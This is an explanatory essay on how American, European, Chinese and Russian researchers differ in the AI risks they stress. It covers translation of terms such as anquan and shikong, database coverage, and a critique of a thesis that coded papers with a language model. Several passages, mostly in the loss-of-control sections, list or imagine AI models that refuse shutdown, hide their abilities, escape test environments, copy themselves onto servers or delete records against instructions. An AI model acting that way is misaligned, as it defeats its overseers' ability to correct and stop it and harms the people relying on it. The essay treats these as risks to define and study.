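# How national academic communities differ in which AI risks they take seriously

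## What is being compared, and the main risks in dispute

Scholars in many countries study the dangers of artificial intelligence. Some write about human extinction, others about privacy, unemployment, public disorder or reliance on foreign technology. Commentators often speak of an American, a European or a Chinese view of AI risk. Anyone trying to reach international agreement on AI safety has reason to ask whether researchers hold such national views and, if so, why.

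The reactions to ChatGPT in 2023 show how far apart the descriptions can be. In March of that year, the American company OpenAI gave its chatbot a stronger underlying model, GPT-4. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

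Eight days later the Italian data protection authority, for quite different reasons, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to Liguori and Foco's *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (2023), the authority objected that OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it collected, had no proper legal basis for training on that data, gave out information that was not always accurate, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. The authority later fined the company 15 million euros (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). The Court of Rome annulled that decision in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds alone, and the judges did not examine the alleged infringements, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's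 order* (2026).

Scholars at Huaqiao University in China saw AI as a threat to the authority of the state. Their article, available in English as *A Reshaped World?*, argues that once anyone can produce convincing text and video, the government and the mainstream media lose their hold over what people accept as true. It adds that deepfakes worsen social divisions and that people can dismiss even accurate material as fake. It also warns that a foreign state could use the interests and habits users reveal in conversation to target particular groups with ideological persuasion.

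In *Culturological reconstruction of ChatGPT's socio-cultural threats and information security of Russian citizens*, Bylevskiy, writing in Moscow, described ChatGPT as a cross-border library service that OpenAI runs under US law. Bylevskiy argued that OpenAI chooses the texts and sets the filters, and that whatever a Russian user types may leak abroad. The paper recommended warning labels, Russian-made alternatives and, if necessary, blocking ChatGPT. Bylevskiy thought predictions that machines would enslave or destroy people were inflated and distracted from these nearer problems.

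The four texts do not represent four national positions. The open letter raises propaganda and job losses before nonhuman minds. The Huaqiao scholars also discuss leaked personal data, racial bias and the Italian ban. A regulator issued the Italian order, so it is not evidence of what Italian academics think. Comparing countries requires first distinguishing the risks, and then who is speaking.

### The families of risk

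An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Loss of control* means AI systems acting outside human direction in a way that people cannot correct, though definitions differ between countries. The two often appear together, but neither implies the other. An automated trading system could escape its operators' control and ruin a bank without endangering humanity, and an AI fully under human control could help someone start a pandemic. Fear of losing control also appears outside English-language writing. The second version of China's official AI safety framework, analysed by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), calls for human control at critical stages and proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

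*Misuse* is harm that people do with a system that works as they want it to. The standard examples are cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Misuse differs from loss of control in who or what intends the harm, so the remedies differ too. Restricting access to a model helps against a terrorist, but much less against a model that evades its own developers.

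*Discrimination and privacy* cover harms to particular people from systems in ordinary use, such as a hiring program that marks down women. In the European Union these are matters of fundamental rights under the EU's Charter, and much of the scholarship is legal. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) make a strong version of the privacy argument in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*. Language models memorise part of their training text, between 0.1 and 10 percent of it word for word by the estimates the paper cites. The researchers argue that if someone can extract a person's data from a model by means reasonably likely to be used, the model is itself personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Uploading the model to a public repository then counts as processing that data, and the person may be entitled to have the information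 erased from the model. Erasure is hard. When the researchers edited a fact about the US president in a small model, it gave the new answer to the test question but the old answer to a related one. The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark reject the premise that a model can itself be personal data, on the ground that training turns personal data into abstract numerical weights.

*Labour* risks concern the loss or degradation of work, and those harmed can be workers or whole countries. The open letter's signatories worried about workers, fearing the automation of all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". *A Reshaped World?* describes harm to poorer countries, which compete on cheap labour and lose out because AI reduces the demand for it while the countries that own the models keep the gains.

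English-speaking readers are most likely to underrate the *content and social stability* family of risks, which concerns what a system produces and how that affects public order. Chinese regulation uses the term "content security" for keeping prohibited or destabilising material out of AI output. The concern also appears in technical work. One test for Chinese language models, which the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* summarises, sorts unsafe behaviour into eight scenarios, including insults, discrimination, incitement to crime or rumour, and "sensitive topics". More politically, the Chinese article *ChatGPT等生成式人工智能诱发意识形态风险的机制、逻辑与治理*, on how generative AI creates ideological risk, argues that such systems weaken the cohesion of mainstream ideology.

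*Sovereignty and dependence* covers the risks a state faces when it relies on other states' technology. Technological sovereignty is the ability to build and run key systems without foreign suppliers. Information sovereignty is a state's claim to govern the information, data and networks within its borders. A country could have either without the other. For example, if it runs a foreign model on local servers under local censorship, it has information sovereignty but not technological sovereignty.

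These last two families overlap heavily. Байша and Трофимов (2026), in *Об идеологических предвзятостях генеративного ИИ*, study how ChatGPT represents the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and warn that models trained on Western media can reproduce a Western-centred account. In China, *ChatGPT的涉华话语构建* reports on conversations with ChatGPT about keywords related to "socialism with Chinese characteristics", and concludes that the chatbot serves as an agent of American and Western ideology. That complaint is plausibly about content, foreign dependence and bias at once, so anyone who counts papers by risk needs a rule for classifying such cases.

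Governments also classify AI risks differently. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), China separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its applications. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. One of the American documents lists the qualities of a trustworthy system rather than particular risks.

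### A country's literature and a country's researchers

A *national literature* is the work published in a country's own venues and language. A *national community* is the set of researchers who work in that country, wherever and in whatever language they publish. For example, a computer scientist in Beijing might post papers in English on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and also write about AI ethics for a Chinese journal. The English papers are part of the Chinese community's work but not of the Chinese literature. A reader who searches only Chinese journals, or only in English, would find one of these interests and conclude that the researcher lacks the other.

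Researchers often collaborate across this boundary. *AI entanglements*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, identified nearly 37,000 English-language papers relevant to AI that Chinese and European researchers co-wrote between 2017 and 2022. Assigning each of those papers to one national outlook would be arbitrary.

"Anglophone" can mislead for the same reason. It can mean people in the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, or it can mean the language in which much of the world's research community now publishes. Nolte, Finck and Meding made their distinctly European argument about the GDPR in English, from Tübingen. The prominent signatories to the pause letter include Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, two professors from the Sorbonne and one from Tübingen. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating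 AI Publications, 2000-2025*, calculates that China's share of the world's AI publications was near 36 percent in 2025, so the English-language literature can't be taken to represent the views of the English-speaking countries. It is safer to describe texts as "English-language" and to identify people by country.

Studies that compare countries do not always distinguish a national literature from a national academic community. *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025), a Helsinki master's thesis, compares 844 articles by authors at Chinese institutions, taken from a Chinese database, with 598 English-language articles by authors at EU institutions, taken from an international index. The Chinese sample therefore represents a national literature written largely for domestic readers, while the European sample represents work written for an international audience. The comparison leaves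 out French and German articles in French and German journals, as well as everything the Chinese authors published abroad. Jiang is open about this practical choice, but some of the contrast may come from the difference in audience.

### The databases and what they leave out

Most claims about a national literature rest on a search in one of a handful of databases, and each has its own blind spot.

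China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) is the largest bibliographic database in China and consists mainly of full texts in Chinese. It is the natural source for Chinese work in law, philosophy and political science, but a poor one for technical safety work that Chinese laboratories release in English. Russia's counterpart is the Russian Science Citation Index (РИНЦ), on the eLIBRARY platform. It includes articles such as *Темная сторона генеративного искусственного интеллекта в экономике и менеджменте* (Дробот, Макаров and colleagues, 2025), on the "dark side" of generative AI in economics and management. Neither database covers both sides of an international comparison.

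Web of Science and Scopus, the two big commercial indexes, favour established journals and English, and often exclude preprints and conference proceedings, as Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*. This is a serious omission for AI, where much of the technical work appears at conferences. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) found that of the 5.9 million records that the core Web of Science indexes share with a rival database, 99.31 percent were in English, 3,915 were in Chinese and 1,978 were in Russian. (The full Web of Science includes a further index with more records in other languages.) ИСИЭЗ НИУ ВШЭ's *Публикационная активность в области ИИ* (2024), a survey from the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, counts AI papers in Scopus alone, so its total for Russia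 omits articles that appear only in the Russian index.

OpenAlex, a free rival database, was meant to correct this bias and partly does. In *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex*, Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024) found that 75 percent of its papers were labelled as English, compared with more than 96 percent in Web of Science. But software assigns the labels from titles and abstracts, which Chinese and Russian journals often supply in English as well. After checking thousands of articles by hand, the team estimated that about 5.5 million Chinese papers and 4 million Russian ones are labelled as English.

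OpenAlex's coverage of China is a worse problem. Zheng and colleagues found that some 60 to 70 percent of its Chinese papers from 2003 to 2011 came from CNKI, but that almost none were being added from CNKI by 2016. Anyone who uses OpenAlex to study how Chinese-language scholars reacted to ChatGPT's release in late 2022 will miss nearly all of them, and the search results won't show that they are missing.

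The last source is arXiv, the open server where researchers post papers before peer review. Papers appear there quickly, and it covers machine learning well, but they are overwhelmingly in English. Legal scholars, philosophers and political scientists, who produce much of the writing on rights, stability and sovereignty, use it far less. Differences between arXiv and CNKI may therefore reflect the divide between engineers and humanists as much as the one between Americans and Chinese.

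### Scholars, governments and publics

A government's list of risks records what officials agreed to publish, often after bargaining between ministries. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares such lists across 44 American and Chinese documents to find subjects the two sides could discuss. The comparison describes policy positions and cannot show what researchers in either country believe.

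Public debate is also separate from academic debate. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sampled North American news coverage and found that 50.9 percent dealt with societal risks, 32.9 percent with legal and rights-related risks, and 6.7 percent with existential risks. A reader who inferred American academic priorities from American newspapers would miss almost all of the academic literature on extinction. News coverage also shows only what editors print, so public opinion has to be surveyed separately.

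Scholars' views still matter to policy, because officials borrow from them. Yi Zeng was lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote an expert explainer of China's second safety framework and singled out its treatment of extreme risks as especially important. In the research that Jiang reviews, however, Chinese academics advise government and companies through formal and informal channels but have no say in the final decision.

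Political leaders can also influence what experts say, which makes public statements harder to interpret. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that a prominent Chinese expert may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But where the leadership has not yet settled its position, experts have considerable room to speak for themselves, so their statements are some evidence of what they think. The essay also acknowledges that some may speak about AI safety partly to join an international circle of farsighted scientists. Western academics have careers and funders to think of too, so the same caution should apply everywhere.

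### The claim to be tested

Researchers writing in English are usually said to give unusual weight to extinction and loss of control, continental Europeans to rights and privacy, and Chinese scholars to social stability, security and uncontrollable systems. Russian scholars are said to emphasise sovereignty and information security, which in Russian usage covers the content that reaches society as well as the networks that carry it. Dong's *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), written at Tsinghua University for *China Daily*, gives a variant in which the United States stresses existential risk, Europe ethics and trustworthy AI, and China the idea of AI safety as a global public good. Its account of China resembles diplomatic speeches more than the Huaqiao scholars' worries about rumour and ideological infiltration, and it omits Russia. To test whether researchers themselves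 differ by country, one would need to compare Chinese lawyers with European lawyers and Russian engineers with American ones, in every language they publish in. If the differences disappear under that comparison, they are mostly differences between disciplines and databases.

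## Whether the same word names the same risk

In July 2024 the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party called for a system to regulate the *anquan* (安全) of artificial intelligence. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, quotes the party's own English translation, in which the aim is to "ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". "Security" would have been an equally correct translation, but it would have made many English readers think of hackers or spies. Anyone comparing what Chinese and American writers fear has to start with the original words and what each writer means by them.

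### One word for safety and security

English speakers mostly use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who mean harm. AI researchers also use "safety" more narrowly, for work on extreme risks such as loss of control. Chinese uses *anquan* for all of these. Compounds can make the meaning clear (*wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity, *neirong anquan* is content security), but the word often stands alone. In Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), Jeff Ding, an American political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, warns that the meaning is sometimes unclear in policy documents and industry papers.

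The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and translators differ over which to use. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, drafted *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), and the American think tank CSET explained the two meanings in a footnote to its translation. For a later draft standard, the Chinese drafters supplied an English title with the word "security", but CSET used "safety" because it judged that the text dealt mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems.

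CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025) translates the name of the second version of China's AI framework, released in September 2025, as "AI Security Governance Framework", while SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) translates it as "AI Safety Governance Framework". The translation of a set of TC260 guidelines varied in the same way the following spring. LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) uses "security" for the draft, and SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) uses "safety" for the final text.

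The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security." DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a think tank's white paper uses "security" even where the subject is Asimov's laws of robotics. Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the sense is ambiguous, as does Ding in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Translation into Chinese creates the same ambiguity, as in the title of the Chinese edition of the International AI Safety Report, which uses *anquan*. Searching English translations for "AI safety" therefore partly measures translators' habits.

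Context sometimes shows which risk a term refers to. Sheehan found that the 2024 clause in the party's document appeared near disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards, while AI-generated content came up in a separate section. Sheehan concluded from this that the party meant large-scale threats to public safety.

In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville reaches a different conclusion from another text. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Some Western analysts took this as a sign that the companies also worried about AI going rogue. Colville points to national standards that officials were already drafting, to which ten of the 17 signatories contributed. The standards name 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.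 Colville infers that the companies also understood the pledge as putting political security first. That may be right, but standards for public chatbots are only indirect evidence of what the companies meant by a separate pledge. On Sheehan's reading, the party had used the same word in a different sense five months before the pledge.

The word can also cover very different risks within one document. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the *anquan* risks include chatbots that invent facts, biased algorithms, models that refuse to shut down, and countries that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips. The English table of contents labels this whole group "Inherent safety risks of AI", though few English-speaking researchers would consider a chip embargo an AI safety risk.

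### "Controllable"

The ambiguity of the Chinese word *kekong* (可控) is harder to notice because its usual translation, "controllable", seems clear. An engineer would read "China must ensure that its AI is controllable" as a demand that operators be able to stop the system. The sentence can also mean that China must hold the technology itself rather than depend on a foreign supplier, which is the sense in the common slogan *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable". A Chinese-built model that nobody could switch off would be controllable only in this second sense.

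For years senior Chinese leaders called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks, from the context, that they meant national security and sovereign control over AI more than the technical safety of the systems. Treating every such phrase as evidence of concern about AI escaping human control would date that concern too early.

### Russian, German and French

The Russian word *bezopasnost* (безопасность) covers both safety and security, as the Chinese *anquan* does. "The state must guarantee the *bezopasnost* of AI" could call for reliable software or for protection against foreign sabotage.

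*Informatsionnaya bezopasnost*, "information security", causes a different problem because the English phrase has a narrower meaning. Bylevskiy's article about ChatGPT has the "information security of Russian citizens" in its title, which might have led an English reader to expect a paper on stolen passwords. Martynova and Shcherbovich (2024), in *Digital transformation in Russia*, present "information security" as the traditional Russian term for cybersecurity. That covers firewalls but leaves out the content that also worried Bylevskiy.

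The German word *Sicherheit* can mean safety, security or certainty. "*Die Sicherheit des Systems ist nicht gewährleistet*" can mean either that the system may injure someone or that an intruder could get in. Engineers who need the distinction write *funktionale Sicherheit* for safety and *Informationssicherheit* for security, or borrow the English words.

The French words *sûreté* and *sécurité* swap meanings between industries. In nuclear power, *sûreté* means preventing accidents. In aviation, it means protection against attackers, and *sécurité* means safe flying. Writers on AI use both words, so readers have to look at their examples to tell which risk they mean.

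### Two glossaries instead of one

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security since 2019. The American and Chinese security experts taking part ran into this problem. They decided they needed to know precisely what the other side meant by its terms, so each team wrote its own glossary.

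Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes how American and Chinese teams compared definitions that agencies of their two governments had published. The teams did not look for "the lowest common denominator" because a joint definition would have left out whatever the two sides disagreed about, and they wanted to see those disagreements. Some terms also had no exact counterpart. An American "decision point" is a place and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese team could offer only a similar concept, the decision a commander reaches after receiving and interpreting orders from above.

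The teams discussed six terms in Munich in February 2024. That August, each side published a much longer glossary. The American one is Brookings (2024), and the Chinese one is Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), which has 26 numbered entries, from weapons to the chain of decision. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that the two sides put forward 20 terms about risk in February 2025 and each defined nine of them. The American nine, which Brookings published in March, appear to be catastrophic risk, existential risk, controllability, governability, intentional and unintentional escalation, an out-of-control military crisis, strategic stability and dual-use technology. Brookings added one more term on 20 January 2026, the same day CISS posted *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part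 II)* (2026), which deals with loss of control.

The Americans stress that their definitions are not official. The Chinese working group consists largely of international relations scholars and people from military institutions, so its entries are better evidence of how those groups use the terms than of how Chinese computer scientists do.

| Term | Brookings | Tsinghua CISS |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | People can understand, regulate and manage how an AI system decides and what it produces | Human judgment enters at every stage, so that people can supervise, intervene in and stop the system; a human bears final responsibility |
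| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have training on a tested weapon | A human confirms at critical points, such as verifying the target and just before the strike |
| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets with no further human action, even if an operator could override them | "Unacceptable" ones are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what humans can predict |

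Suppose a bank's lending model is so complex that nobody can explain its decisions, but named managers supervise it and can switch it off. It would fail the American test of controllability, which first requires people to understand the system, but would arguably pass the Chinese one. (The Americans cover switching a system off under a separate term, governability.) If engineers understand a model and manage it well, but nobody is accountable for its mistakes, it would pass only the American test.

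An officer might click "approve" before every strike with only two seconds to look and no idea why the software picked the target. This is arguably meaningful human control in the Chinese sense, because a human confirms each strike, but it is not the informed decision that the Americans require. An officer who sends a well-tested missile into an area known to hold only enemy radars, and lets it choose among them, might satisfy the American definition. The Chinese definition would exclude this case because nobody confirms the target before the strike.

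The entries on autonomous weapons differ most. Under the American definition, an armed drone that finds and kills people on its own is an autonomous weapon even if it has a recall button. It is not an "unacceptable" one under the Chinese definition, which requires all five features together. The American definition describes a whole class of weapons, while the Chinese one describes the part of that class that China would prohibit. Still, negotiators who agreed to ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons" without reading the list might ban far fewer weapons than they expected.

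Translation remained a problem even for these teams. The Chinese phrase *anquan, kekao, kekong* in the 2024 glossary became "secure, reliable, manageable" in English, but in the entry on loss of control, CISS translated the same words as "safe, reliable, and controllable".

Researchers who share a language also may not mean the same thing by a term. The American team defines existential risk as permanent harm to at least a fifth of the world's population, or even the temporary loss of half the world's infrastructure or livable environment. A week-long power failure across most of the world could meet that definition, though it would be far from an existential risk in the usual sense.

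### How much counts as loss of control

Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry on loss of control, *shikong* (失控). Li begins by stating that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI. Li therefore starts from the opposite term, control, and treats anything that falls short of it as loss of control. Under the resulting definition from Tsinghua CISS, loss of control occurs when either the system does not operate according to the goals that humans intended or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

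The "or" makes this definition very broad. A system is out of control if it fails to do what people intend or if they cannot supervise and correct it. Read literally, that includes a translation program that gets a sentence wrong, and a medical program that works perfectly through a night when nobody can monitor or stop it. The definition sets no minimum for harm or duration, and it applies whether or not people can recover.

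Li surely had more serious cases in mind. The entry quotes the second Chinese framework's scenario, in which an AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. But Li also lists agents that stray from their expected behaviour, and terrorists who use a model to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In the terrorist case, the knowledge has escaped control, though the model may obey its user perfectly. Most English-language researchers would call that misuse, and elsewhere Li does too. A March 2026 Tsinghua CISS report on non-state actors calls such uses *lanyong* (滥用), "misuse", including in the title of Li's chapter. Chinese experts can distinguish misuse from loss of control, but a count of papers that mention *shikong* could still mix the two.

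Li also suggests adapting two tests from international law, which courts use to decide when a state answers for the acts of an armed group, by putting an AI system in the place of the group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the act in question. The choice of test would matter a great deal for an AI agent that books a business trip, because it takes dozens of small steps that nobody ordered. Its user might have overall control throughout but effective control over hardly any of those steps, so by the stricter test the agent would be out of control even when it was working as intended.

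English-language definitions are mostly narrower, though they also differ from one another. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of them. The EU's code of practice refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The American glossary's definition requires only that humans cannot direct or oversee the system.

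If a company's AI agent deleted customer records against instructions, and engineers stopped it ten minutes later and restored a backup, the Chinese definition would cover the incident. The International AI Safety Report's would not, because recovery was easy, and the EU's might, depending on how much weight one gives to "reliably". If the agent had instead copied itself to servers around the world and nobody could stop it, all of the definitions would apply.

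Researchers who write in English complain about the vagueness as well. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls the term "poorly defined to date", and the paper notes that a chatbot getting round a guardrail technically counts as loss of control. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, has proposed grading events by severity, from deviation, through damage that people can contain with difficulty, to strict loss of control, which is permanent. Mueller and Snell (2026) object that even researchers who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is, although Li does start with that question.

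Chinese regulators have used *shikong* ("loss of control") for both small and very large failures. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that May 2026 guidelines on AI agents list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. It also reports that an expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website explained the 2025 principle of "preventing loss of control" as a guard against threats to human survival.

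In the 2026 framework, TC260 applies *shikong* to a single robot that goes wrong in a warehouse or on a production line. It has a separate phrase, *tuoli renlei kongzhi* (脱离人类控制), for AI that escapes human control altogether. It puts models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities or break out of a test environment under "behaviour deviating from expectations". Someone who searched only for *shikong* could therefore miss these behaviours.

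### Checking a term before counting it

A short procedure prevents most of these mistakes:

1. Find the original term. If the source is a translation, look up the Chinese, Russian, German or French word behind "safety", "security" or "control".
2. Find its definition in that same source. If there is none, use the writer's examples and the items listed nearby, as Sheehan did with the party's 2024 document. A definition from another document is only a hint.
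3. List what the term includes, and check whether the source discusses the same danger under another name.
4. Only then count or compare, using the items on the list instead of the word. From the 2026 Chinese framework, for example, the warehouse robot would go under malfunction, the model that refuses to shut down under loss of control, and the chip embargo under dependence on foreign technology.

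## Counting which risks a literature discusses

Once the terms are clear, a researcher can collect papers from two countries and calculate the fraction of each collection that discusses a given risk, called the risk's *topic share*. If 300 of 500 papers discuss privacy, its topic share is 60 percent. Topic share measures only attention, so a paper that calls fears of runaway AI ridiculous adds as much to the share for loss of control as one that predicts disaster.

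Jiang's Helsinki thesis is probably the fullest comparison of this kind between China and the EU. It is also useful for learning how such counts go wrong, because Jiang describes each step in enough detail for others to check.

### How Jiang counted

In January 2025 Jiang searched the Chinese database CNKI for articles about AI and either morality or ethics. For European articles, Jiang searched Web of Science for the words "artificial", "intelligence" and "ethics" somewhere in the title, abstract or keywords. Both searches covered 2015 to 2024, and together they found 2,339 Chinese articles and 879 European ones.

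Jiang then cut the Chinese set to a more comparable size. Jiang kept all the science papers but, for any year with at least 30 social science papers, kept only the 30 percent of those that CNKI ranked as most relevant. The European papers had to be free to read or available through the University of Helsinki. After a check of the titles, 844 Chinese and 598 European papers remained.

*AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022), an earlier review of the Chinese literature, relied on coding 328 publications by hand. Jiang wanted to cover more papers and used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, to read them. For each paper, the model had to answer yes or no to whether it discussed each of 29 topics: 13 issues, 11 solutions and 5 kinds of participant, such as companies.

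Jiang checked the answers against hand coding of 78 papers. To choose them, Jiang split the full set of papers into eight groups by region, by science or social science, and by period (2015 to 2019 or 2020 to 2024), then drew ten at random from each group, except one that had only eight.

### What Jiang found

Both sets of papers often discussed privacy and "autonomy and agency". The Chinese papers more often discussed security and "uncontrollability", which Jiang defines as AI behaviour beyond human understanding or control. The EU papers more often discussed transparency, fairness and inclusivity. Misinformation was a minor topic in both.

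Attention also shifted between the two periods. Chinese authors wrote more about privacy, transparency and fairness, though less under the heading of human rights. Chinese scientists wrote more about severe harms. The EU papers discussed unemployment and uncontrollability less.

Chinese and European papers both mostly proposed ethical standards and responsible use as solutions, but the Chinese papers discussed legislation more. The European papers put more emphasis on human oversight and ethical product design, and they came to discuss legislation less while the EU was writing its AI Act.

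Jiang attributes the differences mainly to Confucian and liberal traditions and the EU's Charter, but the counts alone cannot test this explanation. The thesis presents the topic shares in charts, and its appendix lists only numbers of papers. The text therefore gives the direction of each difference but seldom its size, so readers often cannot tell from it whether "more" means a gap of three percentage points or thirty.

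### Lawyers and engineers

Science papers make up 16 percent of Jiang's Chinese set (139 of 844) and 55 percent of the European set (327 of 598). This imbalance could create the appearance of a national difference where none exists.

Suppose that social scientists everywhere mention some risk in 60 percent of their papers, and other scientists everywhere in 30 percent. The Chinese set, which is 84 percent social science, would then mention it in about 55 percent of papers (0.84 × 60 + 0.16 × 30), and the European set, which is 45 percent social science, in about 44 percent (0.45 × 60 + 0.55 × 30). A reader might attribute this gap to national culture, even though Chinese and European researchers in the same field behave identically.

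Jiang's selection reduced this problem. Before it, only 7 percent of the Chinese articles were science papers, and the same example would have given a gap of about 13 points.

The mix of disciplines matters more if scientists and social scientists write about different things. Jiang charted the two groups separately and reports that they follow a similar pattern of issues in both regions. If the share of papers discussing each issue is also close, the mix can't explain much of the regional difference in issues. It is a bigger concern for solutions, because scientists in both regions concentrate more on technical fixes. Jiang also drew most of the Chinese papers from a social science index that includes law, so China's apparent enthusiasm for legislation may partly reflect the presence of legal scholars in the sample.

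The mix of disciplines can also hide a real difference. Jiang concludes that social scientists are the ones who emphasise human rights. The EU set has relatively few social scientists, yet it still scores higher on fairness and inclusivity. Its lead might be larger if both sets had equal numbers of social scientists.

Researchers can correct for this by calculating the share separately for each discipline, then combining the results with the same weights for every country. If each discipline gets half the weight, both regions in the example score 45 percent.

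### Which papers got in

The 30 percent rule applied only to China. A paper that CNKI ranks as highly relevant to "AI ethics" is likely to be a general survey, which mentions many risks, while an article on the ethics of AI in radiology may mention two. If the rule favoured surveys, it raised the Chinese shares for most topics. Jiang could have tested this by ranking the European papers too, or by running the model on a random sample of the discarded Chinese papers.

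The European search had a different weakness, in that it could match papers that don't discuss the ethics of AI. *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Qiu, Cheng and Huang, 2025) reports a similar search of Web of Science that collected 6,084 articles from around the world. *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal, published the second-highest number of these. The abstracts of its study protocols have a standard heading, "Ethics and dissemination", for reporting approval by an ethics committee. A protocol for a trial of software that reads X-rays can therefore match a search for AI ethics because of this heading alone. Jiang's check of the titles probably removed most such papers, but the example shows how much a journal's house style can affect search results.

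A search for "ethics" also leaves out people who write about catastrophic risk, so it will find little on that subject in any country. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares papers on AI ethics with papers on AI safety. Words for catastrophic risk appeared only in the safety papers, while the ethics papers dealt mainly with bias, fairness and other effects on people.

This suggests another explanation for the decline Jiang found in European researchers' concern about uncontrollable AI. Those who still worry about it may have started to call their subject "AI safety" or "alignment", so an ethics search would miss their papers. A second search using those labels would test this guess.

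### What the model was asked

Jiang wrote a definition for every topic, but the model received only the names, in Chinese for the Chinese papers and in English for the European ones. "Security" became *anquanxing* (安全性), from the broader word *anquan*. A Chinese paper about self-driving cars that hit pedestrians plainly discusses *anquanxing*, but the same paper in English would discuss safety, and the model might well answer no to "Security". Some of China's greater interest in security may therefore be due to the broader Chinese term.

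The agreement on autonomy is also less solid than it looks, because Jiang's definition of "autonomy and agency" includes people's right to make their own decisions, the danger of AI systems acting on their own, and the rights of AI agents. A Belgian article about patients who want to refuse a computer's diagnosis and a Chinese article on whether a robot can be a legal person would both count, though they have little in common.

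The 13 issues include nothing on ideology, social stability or dependence on foreign technology, so the results could not show these concerns. Extinction has no entry of its own either. The Huaqiao scholars' fear that the state would lose its hold over public opinion would have been counted under misinformation or security, if the model detected it at all. Jiang acknowledges that a fixed list cannot reveal new topics and that the model can misinterpret issues given only by name.

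### The errors and the attempt to correct them

Researchers usually judge a classifier by its *precision*, the fraction of its yes answers that are right, and its *recall*, the fraction of the true cases that it finds. A combined score, F1, is high only if both are high. Jiang reports a case in which a model identifying papers that discussed public education had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.14. It found every such paper, but about six of every seven yes answers were wrong.

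Jiang set an F1 of 0.65 as the standard for a good result. The model received a score for each of 29 topics in each of eight groups of papers, and 72.8 percent of these 232 scores met the standard. The share was almost as high for Chinese papers (71.6 percent) as for English ones (74.1 percent), but the model did worst on Chinese social science papers from 2020 to 2024, which make up 568 of the 844 Chinese papers. Jiang dropped public education, algorithmic literacy and environmental harms, the three least reliable topics.

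For the remaining topics, Jiang applied a correction that does not work. Jiang counted each yes as 1 and each no as 0. For every topic in every group, Jiang multiplied these numbers by the fraction of the model's answers that the hand coding had confirmed, then rounded results of 0.5 or more to a yes and the rest to a no.

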